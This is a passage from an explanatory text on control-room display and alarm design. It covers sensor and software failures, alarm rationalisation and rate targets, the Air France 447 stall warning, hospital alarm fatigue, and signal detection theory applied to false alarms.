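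The benefit may also be smaller in jobs that involve less diagnosis. As van Paassen and colleagues explained, pilots with a mechanical failure usually reconfigure the aircraft, manage what still works and find somewhere to land, and they leave mechanics to find the cause. Ecological displays for aircraft have therefore concentrated on where the aircraft can safely go. These displays must at first appear alongside the existing instruments, because aviation standardises instruments and pilot training.

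### Overview screens and muted colours

Industry has adopted some of these ideas without the theory. Many older control screens use bright colours for pipes, pumps and liquids, so a red alarm symbol is harder to notice near a red pump that is working normally. Newer designs show the equipment in grey on a grey background and reserve strong colours for abnormal conditions. They place an overview of the whole unit above the detailed pages, and show readings against their normal ranges so the operator can spot a drift without remembering those ranges.

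The best-known test was run in the mid-2000s by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group led by Honeywell. Experienced operators at NOVA Chemicals handled simulated upsets in ethylene plants, some using traditional screens and others using the newer style. Those with the new screens detected the problem before the first alarm 48% of the time, against 10% for those with traditional screens. They dealt with it successfully in 96% of cases, against 70%, and took an average of 10.6 minutes, against 18.1.

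These large differences are decent evidence for the new interface as a whole, but very little evidence for muted colours alone, because the interface also changed the layout, navigation and grouping of information. The two groups of operators also worked on different plant units, and the consortium was testing design guidelines it had developed itself.

Official guidance increasingly assumes that control screens will follow rules for colour, be arranged in a hierarchy and combine raw data into more meaningful quantities. The *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for all three at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, and draws on a well-known industry handbook for this style of display. "Comfort displays" are at the top of the hierarchy and show the most general information where the whole crew can see it. The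 guide also says that designers should meet operators' needs before those of engineers and physicists, since trying to satisfy everyone at once risks cluttering the screen. Fermilab plans to revise the guide at least once a year.

A consistent style is hard to achieve when the screens come from many suppliers. In *Control Room of the Future*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) studied the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the power grid in the country's east and south. Each control room operator has seven main screens. Training scenarios involved 28 applications. Operators used 10 to 12 of these heavily, and each operator arranged the applications differently. Two operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the training. In one case, investigating an alarm took two and a half minutes and began with checks of the alarm list, a diagram of the network, the electricity market software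 and the system that monitors and controls equipment remotely.

The operator has to carry information from one of these applications to the next, just as the operator of the feed tank has to carry numbers between gauges. Goodwin and colleagues found that the applications were poorly integrated and visually inconsistent, and proposed 25 guidelines for improving them. Their recordings of two people can show how operators piece a situation together, but measuring how much time an integrated display would save requires a comparison with redesigned screens.

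### When a sensor fails

A display that combines readings can also combine their errors. Suppose the feed tank's inflow meter sticks at 90 cubic metres an hour while the true flow is 120. The inflow and outflow bars match and the line between them is vertical, so the display shows the tank in balance even though it will overflow in half an hour. Separate gauges would show the same false reading, but they would not combine it with the other readings into a convincing picture of a healthy plant.

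Small errors grow when a display subtracts one reading from another. If both flow meters can be wrong by 2%, an inflow of 120 may be off by 2.4 and an outflow of 90 by 1.8. In the worst case, the difference of 30 is off by 4.2, or 14%, and the estimated 30 minutes until the tank is full could be anywhere from about 26 to 35.

Critics of ecological design objected early on that most of the first experiments assumed complete and reliable sensors. Researchers later compared an ecological interface with a conventional piping and instrumentation diagram, using either all the sensors that could help or only the bare minimum. The ecological interface with full instrumentation gave the best diagnosis of all. With minimal instrumentation, its performance fell much more steeply than the diagram's and ended up slightly below it, though this difference was not statistically significant. A plant may therefore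 gain nothing from an ecological interface if it lacks the sensors to support it.

The remedy begins with redundancy, meaning more than one way to find out the same thing. In the earlier example, the level stayed at 85 while the meters implied that it should be rising by 30 cubic metres an hour. A leak would explain this, but so would an outflow meter reading 90 when the true outflow was 120. A meter at the entrance to the next unit can show which explanation is right. If it reads 120, the tank's outflow meter is wrong, and if it reads 90, the tank is probably leaking.

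The display also has to make it easy to compare readings. In experiments with simulated controls, people have had trouble switching to a backup instrument after their usual one malfunctioned, even when the backup was in plain view. The second reading is better placed next to the first than on another page. Raw readings should stay visible beside the shape that depends on them, and if the system detects that an input may be wrong, the display should mark both the input and everything calculated from it.

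Displays can also draw the connections between a derived shape and the data behind it. A Delft University of Technology paper on air traffic control, also called *Ecological interface design*, applied this idea to a diagram of the courses and speeds that are safe for an aircraft. The work was a response to concerns about how well ecological displays cope with incorrect sensor data. A controller who can trace a forbidden zone on the diagram to the aircraft that produces it can treat a zone in an impossible place as a possible sign of bad data.

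The objection still holds, but it applies to conventional displays as well as ecological ones. At Milford Haven, a false valve indication misled operators who had conventional screens.

### When the display itself stops working

A failed sensor corrupts one reading, but if the software behind the display freezes, every reading may be out of date while the screen looks normal. This happened in Ohio on 14 August 2003, in the hours before a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

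The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled shortly after 2:14 that afternoon. From then on the control room received no new alarms, and nothing on the screens showed that the alarm system had failed. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in good condition.

The server running the alarm software failed at 2:41 and its backup at 2:54. The system automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the servers. The restart did not bring the alarms back, and the staff did not check with the control room that they were working. Three major transmission lines failed between 3:05 and 3:41. Neighbouring utilities telephoned about problems that FirstEnergy's operators could not see on their own screens. The first clear sign that the operators knew their system was faulty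 came at 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms had stopped. The cascade of failures that blacked out the region began soon after four o'clock.

The regional coordinator, which was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's part of the grid, also had a display problem. It relied on a program that estimated the state of the network every few minutes, but an analyst had switched off the automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to switch them back on.

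A display can guard against this with a heartbeat, a signal that the software sends at regular intervals as long as it is working. Suppose the alarm program sends one every five seconds. If 15 seconds pass without one, a separate device covers the alarm list with a warning that the alarms have stopped. The device has to be separate because a frozen program may be unable to report that it has frozen. The heartbeat should also pass through the same steps as a real alarm. At FirstEnergy, a check that the server was switched on would not have detected the original fault, because the alarm software stalled almost half an hour before the server went down.

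Each reading should likewise carry the time of its last update, and the display should change the appearance of any value that is too old. For the feed tank, a level that is ten minutes old may be wrong by 5 cubic metres, which is a third of the remaining space. Blanking an old value is safer than leaving it looking current, but showing it with its age is better still, because an operator can use an old reading if they know it is old. Software that reasons from the readings should also check their age, because it can report a completely false conclusion about the plant with high confidence if it treats missing data as fresh.

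### Showing what the automation is doing

Operators also need to see the state of the plant's automatic controllers. Suppose a controller keeps the feed tank half full by adjusting the outlet valve, and debris slowly blocks the outlet pipe. The controller compensates by opening the valve from 60% to 95%. The tank stays half full, so a level display shows nothing wrong. Once the valve is fully open, the controller cannot compensate any further, and the tank starts to fill. An operator who could see how far the controller had opened the valve would have known about the blockage much earlier.

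Engineers call it automation transparency when a display directly shows an automatic system's responsibilities, goals, activities or effects. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested it in three experiments with licensed crews on a full-scope nuclear simulator. The first two dealt with automation of individual components, including controllers like the one on the tank, interlocks (which block an action until certain conditions hold) and protections (which step in when a variable becomes dangerous). Making these visible appeared to improve the crews' performance in both.

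In the third experiment, the automation carried out procedures that the crew would normally perform. Separate displays represented it as an agent working alongside the crew. The researchers did not find the same benefits.

One possible reason is that a display can show a controller's actions on the picture of the equipment it controls, so an operator looking at a valve also sees what the controller is doing to it. A procedure spans many components, and following it on a separate display means looking away from the plant. It may also be harder to convey why a program chose a step than to show that a valve is 95% open. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the way the display presented it.

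Skraaning and Jamieson advised caution in extending the transparency principle to software that acts as an agent. There is reasonable evidence that visibility helps with component automation. For software that runs whole procedures, even if a screen listing every step looks helpful, a plant would need to test its own displays with its own crews before relying on them to keep people informed.

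## How alarm systems are designed and how they fail

Most of a plant's measurements are on display pages that nobody has open, so the control system also checks readings itself and alerts the operator when one goes wrong. *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report from the International Society of Automation, includes the need for a timely response in its definition of an alarm, but control rooms often ignore that part. For example, many plants announce a scheduled pump start in the same way as a fire, even though the pump message requires no response and belongs in a log.

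### From a reading to an alarm

The simplest alarm compares one measurement with a fixed threshold. For example, the 100-cubic-metre vessel from the discussion of situation awareness has a high-level alarm at 92%. Suppose it normally runs about 62% full. When the reading reaches 92%, a buzzer sounds and a flashing line appears in the alarm list. The operator acknowledges the alarm, which stops the buzzer and the flashing. Acknowledging an alarm does not change the process or release any automatic protection that has activated. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a system for running chemical plants with AI agents, makes this explicit.

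Liquid sloshes and sensors are noisy, so a level close to the threshold produces readings on both sides of it. The alarm then switches on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. The usual fix is to add a deadband, h, below the threshold, L. The alarm comes on when the reading reaches L and goes off only when the reading falls below L − h. Here are ten readings, five seconds apart, with L at 92% and h at 2 percentage points.

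| Time (s) | Level (%) | No deadband | Deadband of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6 | Off | Off |
| 5 | 92.1 | On | On |
| 10 | 91.8 | Off | On |
| 15 | 92.3 | On | On |
| 20 | 91.7 | Off | On |
| 25 | 92.4 | On | On |
| 30 | 91.9 | Off | On |
| 35 | 92.2 | On | On |
| 40 | 91.0 | Off | On |
| 45 | 89.8 | Off | Off |

With the deadband, the operator gets one alarm instead of four in under a minute, and it lasts until the level has clearly dropped. But the alarm also stays on for a while after the level is back under the threshold, and if the deadband is too wide, the alarm may never clear. In a vessel that normally ran at 91%, this alarm would stay on indefinitely after a single brief rise above the threshold.

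A delay can also filter noise, by sounding the alarm only if the reading stays at or above the threshold for a set time, such as ten seconds. This works well against brief spikes, but the table has no two consecutive readings of 92% or more, so the alarm would never sound, even though the level stayed around the limit for half a minute. A delay also leaves the operator less time to respond. Ten seconds may be all the time there is on a compressor, though they hardly matter in a vessel that takes half an hour to fill.

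### Deciding which alarms to have

When every alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, cost limited the number. In a modern control system an engineer can add one in a few seconds, and a large plant can accumulate thousands. Rationalisation is the process of reviewing each alarm to decide whether it is justified. A team that includes operators and engineers records what could cause each alarm, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do, and how long there is to do it. HSE's principles for alarm management similarly state that every alarm should have a defined response and that the operator should have time to carry it out before the situation escalates.

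The vessel's high-level alarm fails this test at first. The likely cause of the alarm is a restricted outlet. If the operator doesn't act in time, the level reaches 98% and an automatic trip shuts off the feed and stops the unit. To prevent this, the operator must check the outflow and cut the feed from the control desk, which takes three minutes, including the time for the flow to fall. With the outlet fully blocked and liquid entering at 3.0 cubic metres a minute, the level rises from 92% to 98% in two minutes, so the unit trips a minute before even a correct response can take effect.

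Three minutes of filling adds 9 cubic metres, so the threshold can be no higher than 89%. The team might choose 86%, which gives the operator four minutes. If the only response were to send someone outside to open a bypass valve by hand, which takes 12 minutes, the alarm would have to sound 36 cubic metres below the trip, at 62%. That is the vessel's normal level, so the alarm would be on all day. No threshold would work for this response, and the plant would need a faster response, a bigger vessel or more automatic protection.

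An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequence is and how soon it comes. EEMUA 191, the *Alarm Systems* guide (2024) from a British association of equipment users, offers several ways to combine the two, including a matrix of severity against time. Losing a day's production is a moderate consequence and four minutes is short notice, so the vessel's alarm might get medium priority. Without the automatic trip, the consequence would be a spill of flammable liquid, and the alarm would be high priority.

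Rationalisation also removes alarms. Suppose the vessel has a low-outflow alarm as well, with the same likely cause and response. Unless it gives useful extra warning, the team can remove the alarm and keep the flow reading on the display.

Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' (IChemE) Safety Centre, suggests that an existing plant can often start with its "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often for no good reason. If the alarm priorities are badly out of proportion, however, fixing one alarm at a time can do harm, and the plant needs the full review. The guidance also describes a simple check on any proposed change, which is to work out from the past month's or year's alarm log what operators would have seen with the change in place.

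### Rate targets and what they rest on

The usual targets come from EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition; ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2; and the international standard IEC 62682, now in its second edition (IEC, 2022). The IChemE Safety Centre compiled the figures below from ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191, so a plant working to the newer editions should check the figures against them.

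| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, steady running | About 1, or 2 at most | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms left on for a day or more | Under 5 | More than 20 |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

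Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* defines an alarm flood as starting when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ending when fewer than five occur in a ten-minute period. The gap between the two thresholds is a deadband on the alarm rate, which prevents one long upset from being counted as several short floods.

At Milford Haven, two operators shared 275 alarms in 10.7 minutes, about 26 times the flood limit for one operator. If they had divided the alarms evenly, each would still have faced about 13 times the limit.

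A plant can comfortably meet the 1% target even if alarms overwhelm its operators during a major upset. One per cent of a 30-day month is a little over seven hours, while the final 10.7 minutes at Milford Haven would take up about 0.02% of a month. Average alarm rates can also hide periods of overload. Chemical Engineering gives the example of a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just under its action limit of 18, but had long stretches at unacceptable rates.

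Many plants have not met even the target for average alarm rate. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005), a survey of 37 operator consoles by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, found that about a third of the consoles averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation, and about a quarter averaged between one and two.

EEMUA published its guideline values in 1999, and ISA largely adopted similar ones. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the Center for Operator Performance, an industry group, then asked Louisiana State University to test these values experimentally.

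In the first study, students ran a simulated pipeline at one, two, five, ten and 20 alarms in ten minutes. Their response times did not differ at rates up to ten. At 20 they were significantly slower, though less so when the screen grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them in order of arrival. The published paper, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators*, recommended no more than one alarm a minute.

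The second study, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. The operators took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, and response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. At the highest rate, an alarm arrives every 20 seconds, so an operator who handles alarms one at a time and needs 26 seconds for each finishes about 23 in ten minutes and leaves seven waiting. A backlog began to form at this rate, and the operators protected their responses to high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

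Both studies suggest that the targets are cautious, as the article in Chemical Processing also concluded. But the operators in the second study only had to answer alarms. In a real upset they would also be adjusting the plant, talking on the radio and trying to work out what had gone wrong. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the target of one alarm in ten minutes by assuming that an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover. The experiments timed a response in seconds, while the guideline allows minutes for a recovery, so the figures do not really conflict. Nobody has shown that ten is the right threshold for a flood, but it is a reasonable round number, somewhat below the rates at which performance fell in these simulations.

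A good alarm rate also doesn't prove that an operator can deal with a particular alarm. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) argued in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* that relying on rate figures alone largely means assuming that operators will respond reliably in a serious upset. Their method follows one critical alarm through five stages: noticing it, keeping it in view as others arrive, diagnosing the cause, planning a response and carrying it out. For each alarm, an analyst checks 35 statements in about 15 minutes. Analysing all 2,040 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken about 510 hours, so the method is meant only for the few critical alarms.

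### Suppressing and grouping alarms

Rationalisation treats alarms one at a time, but a flood usually comes from a few events that each set off many alarms. When a pump stops unexpectedly, for example, the operator may get alarms for the pump failure, low flow and low discharge pressure. Deadbands don't prevent these alarms, because all three readings are correct.

Suppression by plant state removes alarms that are irrelevant in the current conditions. If the operator has shut down a pump for maintenance, low flow is normal, and the system can hold back the low-flow alarm until the pump is running again. Grouping combines alarms with a common cause into one, so the operator sees "pump failed" and can open it to see the individual flow and pressure alarms. Operators can also shelve an alarm themselves, which silences it for a limited time, for example while a technician replaces a faulty sensor.

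O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, tested these methods on the nuclear simulator at Halden with six crews of two professional operators. Each crew ran 16 scenarios with different combinations of alarm display and processing. Filtering out nuisance alarms cut the total number of alarms by about 50%, and also filtering out redundant alarms brought the reduction to about 75%.

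The crews liked the largest reduction in alarms best, but it made little difference to their performance. They detected and handled every disturbance with or without it. The researchers thought this was because all the alarm systems were well designed and the crews could get the same information from other displays. With only six crews, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Either way, a percentage reduction in alarms is not evidence of a safer plant, although alarm projects often report it as such.

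The experiment also compared hiding the less important alarms until the operator asked for them with moving them to a separate low-priority list that was always visible. The crews preferred hiding them, because the visible list contained little of use and somebody might read it by mistake. They did not want the alarms deleted, since they used them to confirm what had happened. They found nothing important missing in any of the 16 scenarios, but the NRC, the US nuclear regulator that published the study, noted in the same report that designers cannot anticipate every disturbance, so a suppressed alarm may turn out to matter.

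Suppose a pump trips because the pipe feeding it has broken. Low pressure is normal after a trip, so the suppression logic hides the alarm for it. But this time the pressure is low because liquid is pouring onto the ground, and the hidden alarm was one of the few signs of the leak. The logic also depends on accurate information about the plant's state. If a faulty signal shows a running pump as stopped, the system will suppress the pump's alarms while operators still need them.

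### Recognising floods with software

Flood classification software compares each new alarm flood, as it develops, with stored alarm sequences from past floods. If the first eight alarms match the pattern that followed three earlier compressor trips, the software can show the operator "compressor trip" as the likely cause while the remaining alarms are still arriving. Classification is safer than suppression because all the alarms remain available. It is a poor guide to a flood with no precedent, unless the software can report that it has found no good match.

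Published before-and-after measurements of machine learning's effect on alarms in working control rooms in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, although vendors advertise large reductions in alarms. British water companies are developing an Ofwat-funded tool called Smart Alarm Management, meant to sort alarms and identify root causes. Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* reported in November 2026 that the project had finished its system design and its plan for the AI. The project has not yet reported how many alarms the tool removes or whether controllers do better with it.

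Research on a related problem suggests that plant operators should be wary of detection rates measured only in simulation. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 programs for detecting anomalies in plant data on disturbances of the kind an attacker might cause, limiting each program to a false positive rate of 0.1%. On a simulated chemical process, the older statistical methods caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances at the second of four severity levels. On data from a real sodium test facility, detection rates fell, unevenly across methods and disturbances, and neural networks did worst. The simulator and the facility were different processes, so the move from simulated to real data may not explain the whole drop.

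A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check means little without the interval between checks. At that rate, a program that checks once a second, or 86,400 times a day, would produce about 86 false alarms a day. That is more than half of the 144 alarms a day that an operator would receive at the intended rate of one every ten minutes. A program that checks once a minute would produce one or two false alarms a day.

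### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigators. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and fell for more than three minutes.

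A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The A330's stall warning, a voice saying "STALL, STALL" followed by a chirp, comes on when that angle passes a threshold. A small vane measures the angle, but it needs enough airflow to give a valid reading. The designers therefore had the system reject the angle when all three airspeed measurements were below 60 knots (about 110 km/h), and without a valid angle there was no warning. This was meant to prevent false alarms, and it makes sense for an aircraft taxiing to the runway.

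On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped while the stall was getting worse. It had been sounding continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and it stopped at about the time the captain returned to the cockpit. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots.

When the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the angle of attack decreased, the readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. The warning stopped when he pulled the nose up, because the readings became invalid. BEA found that at least twice he seemed to react to the returning warning by pulling up. No valid angle of attack reading was below 35 degrees for the rest of the flight, so the aircraft remained stalled even when the warning was silent.

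The intermittent warning may have made it much harder for the captain to work out what was happening, and BEA suggested that a stall warning that never switches off might be better in some conditions. But the warning logic was not the main cause of the accident. The crew had not responded to 54 seconds of uninterrupted warning, and BEA thought it was probably already too late to recover when the captain returned. It also found that pilots had hardly any training in high-altitude stalls and that other crews had taken the same warning to be false.

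The system's general fault was treating "no valid reading" as "no stall". FirstEnergy's operators faced the same ambiguity when their alarm software froze in 2003, because the absence of alarms could mean either that nothing was wrong or that the alarms weren't working. When an alarm's input becomes invalid, the alarm should show that it is unavailable or hold its last valid state until the data return. Holding the state would have kept the stall warning on, but it could also keep a false warning on after a sensor failed. An aircraft that used this method would therefore need a way to detect whether it was on the ground.

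### Alarm sounds in hospitals

BEA also thought that a sound with no matching symbol on the screens was probably not noticeable enough, because pilots get most of their information by eye. Hospital nurses, by contrast, move between beds and cannot watch every monitor, so they depend on audible alarms, but far too many of these go off.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would be responsible for 374 a day, or 2.6 every ten minutes, a rate that would count as poor in a refinery during steady running. The nurse can also hear alarms from neighbouring beds.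 Most of the heart-rhythm alarms that the researchers checked were false. The next section covers how false alarms affect people's responses.

Alarm rationalisation can also work in hospitals. Whalen, Covelle and colleagues (2014), in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, described how Boston Medical Center changed its default heart-rate limits and stopped sounding a class of minor alarms that reset themselves. When the same conditions were serious enough to need action, the hospital made the alarms high priority and required a nurse to attend to them. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000. The study compared alarms before and after the changes without a control group, but few other explanations could account for such a large drop.

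Alarm sounds can also be hard to learn and tell apart. In 2006, the international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, offered short melodies for different problems, such as those with heart function, breathing and drug delivery. Melodies of the same priority had the same rhythm and number of notes and differed only in pitch. In later tests, nurses had trouble learning the melodies and confused them even after practice.

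Edworthy, Reid and colleagues (2017), in *The Recognizability and Localizability of Auditory Alarms*, designed several alternative sets of sounds and compared them with the melodies. Listeners learned what each sound stood for and then had to identify it. In a separate test they had to tell which loudspeaker it came from, because a nurse also has to find the right bed. The best set used auditory icons, which are sounds that resemble what they stand for, such as a heartbeat for the heart and a rattle of pills for drug delivery. People recognised them much more easily than the melodies. They could also locate them better, probably because a rattle contains many more frequencies than a simple tone, and the ear uses those to judge direction.

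McNeer, Bodzin Horn and colleagues (2018) then tested the icons in a simulated clinical setting, where clinicians identified them faster and more accurately than the melodies. A 2020 amendment added auditory icons to the standard. These tests are good evidence that staff can tell the new sounds apart, but weaker evidence that they can do so on a busy ward, where several alarms may sound together and a loud one can completely mask a quieter one.

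## How false and missed alerts change what people do

Real faults and harmless fluctuations often produce similar readings, so even a well-designed alarm makes mistakes. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever a pump's vibration exceeds a set threshold. Failing pumps usually vibrate more than healthy ones, but some healthy pumps vibrate more than some failing ones. Wherever the engineer sets the threshold, the alarm will miss some failing pumps, flag some healthy ones, or both.

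Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, names four possible results. When a pump is failing, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When the pump is healthy, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The theory also distinguishes sensitivity from the alert threshold, both of which an engineer can change. Sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the average readings of failing and healthy pumps, divided by the spread of the readings. Only better sensors or better analysis can raise it. Moving the threshold doesn't change sensitivity, but a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses.

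The best threshold depends on how common faults are and how much each error costs. If p is the share of checks that involve a failing pump, the program minimises expected cost by alerting when

P(reading | failing) ÷ P(reading | healthy) ≥ [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The left side is how many times more likely the reading is if the pump is failing than if it is healthy. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a failing pump and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The right side is then 999 ÷ 100, so the program should alert once the reading is about ten times more likely to come from a failing pump than from a healthy one. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the program should alert once the reading is about equally likely from a failing or a healthy pump.

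### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose the program catches 95% of failing pumps and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy ones. If 100,000 checks include 100 failing pumps, the program catches 95 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms for the 99,900 healthy pumps. The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, is 95 ÷ (95 + 4,995), or 1.9%.

The table shows what happens when the engineer improves the sensor, raises the threshold or does both. It assumes that readings from healthy and failing pumps follow bell curves of the same width.

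| Pump monitor | Failing pumps caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Better sensor, same threshold | Almost 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| Original sensor, higher threshold | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| Original sensor, much higher threshold | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| Better sensor, much higher threshold | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The better sensor alone barely improves the positive predictive value, because the original monitor missed only five faults. Raising the threshold improves it much more, but the monitor then misses 42 of every 100 failing pumps. The plant needs both changes to make half the alerts true without missing more faults.

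If a miss really is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the original threshold is the best one for the original sensor, even though 98% of its alerts are false. But this calculation treats the harm from each error as fixed. If false alarms make operators respond more slowly or not at all, some of the monitor's correct alerts are no more useful than misses.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is assuming all is well while the alarm is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, so an operator who gets many of them from the pump monitor will respond slowly or not at all. Misses should reduce reliance, so an operator who knows the monitor misses failures will keep checking the vibration readings, and other work will suffer.

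In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of people flying simulated drones. People looked less at a surveillance task when their aid tended to miss problems, and were slower to look at the system gauges after an alert when it tended to give false alarms.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, then tested whether false alarms and misses each affect only one kind of dependence. Thirty-two students used a joystick to control a drifting target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for values outside a safe range. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of the 80 trials. One alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The other gave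 no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

Students whose alarm sometimes sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect alarm. Students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds, so the false alarms made the aid worse than having none. Students whose alarm missed some failures were not slowed in this way and responded in 0.37 seconds when it did sound.

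False alarms also made the students rely less on the system. The false-alarm-prone system never missed an out-of-range gauge, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even on trials when the alarm stayed silent, they controlled the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, presumably because they were still checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because people notice them at once, whereas a miss can pass unnoticed.

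The groups had only eight students each, and a failure occurred in half of all trials, far more often than in a real plant. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reported a different result. As false alerts became more common, student pilots complied less but did better at their other task, while alerts that missed conflicts hurt performance. False alarms are therefore not always the worse error. Which error is worse probably depends on how much work it takes to check an alert, and the hard-to-read gauge made checking difficult.

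### The 70% figure

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 16 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They defined reliability as the share of all cases, alerts and silences together, that the aid gets right. They scored each of 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, though a few comparisons scored 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to worsen performance than to improve it.

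Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a crossover of 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from the aid, and without them there would be no crossover. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. One aid for visual search also helped a great deal although it was right only 67% of the time, below Wickens and Dixon's 70%.

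There is decent evidence that more reliable aids help more, but the 70% figure is a rough summary of results from a few laboratory tasks, not a safety limit. Low reliability is still a concern because, as Wickens and Colcombe pointed out, people may keep depending on a poor aid when they would do better without it.

The figure is even less useful for rare events, because correct rejections count towards reliability. The original pump monitor is right 95% of the time and passes easily, although 98% of its alerts are false. A monitor that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues had this problem with an FAA program that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The program's reliability was above their 65% crossover when they counted all the aircraft pairs it correctly did not flag, and below it when they counted none. They also looked for a crossover in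 positive predictive value, but found no reliable relationship between that value and whether an aid helped.

### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

Researchers call the loss of compliance after many false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for it in real control centres by using radar tracks to study what controllers did around 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the rate varied from 28% to 58%.

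Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that the controllers responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the same team's conference paper on a nearly identical set of alerts, also found that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

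This is strong evidence against a simple rule that false alarms make professionals stop responding. The controllers were already watching the traffic on radar, so they could often judge an alert quickly, whereas Dixon's students had to work out each gauge reading. But it is weaker evidence about conflicts that a controller has overlooked, where the alert matters most. If controllers usually act before the alert, their good record mainly reflects their own monitoring.

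False alerts can also be much more common than they were at these centres. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for en route traffic were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. In a West African system, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The American result may not hold where false alerts are this common.

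### Alerts that state a likelihood

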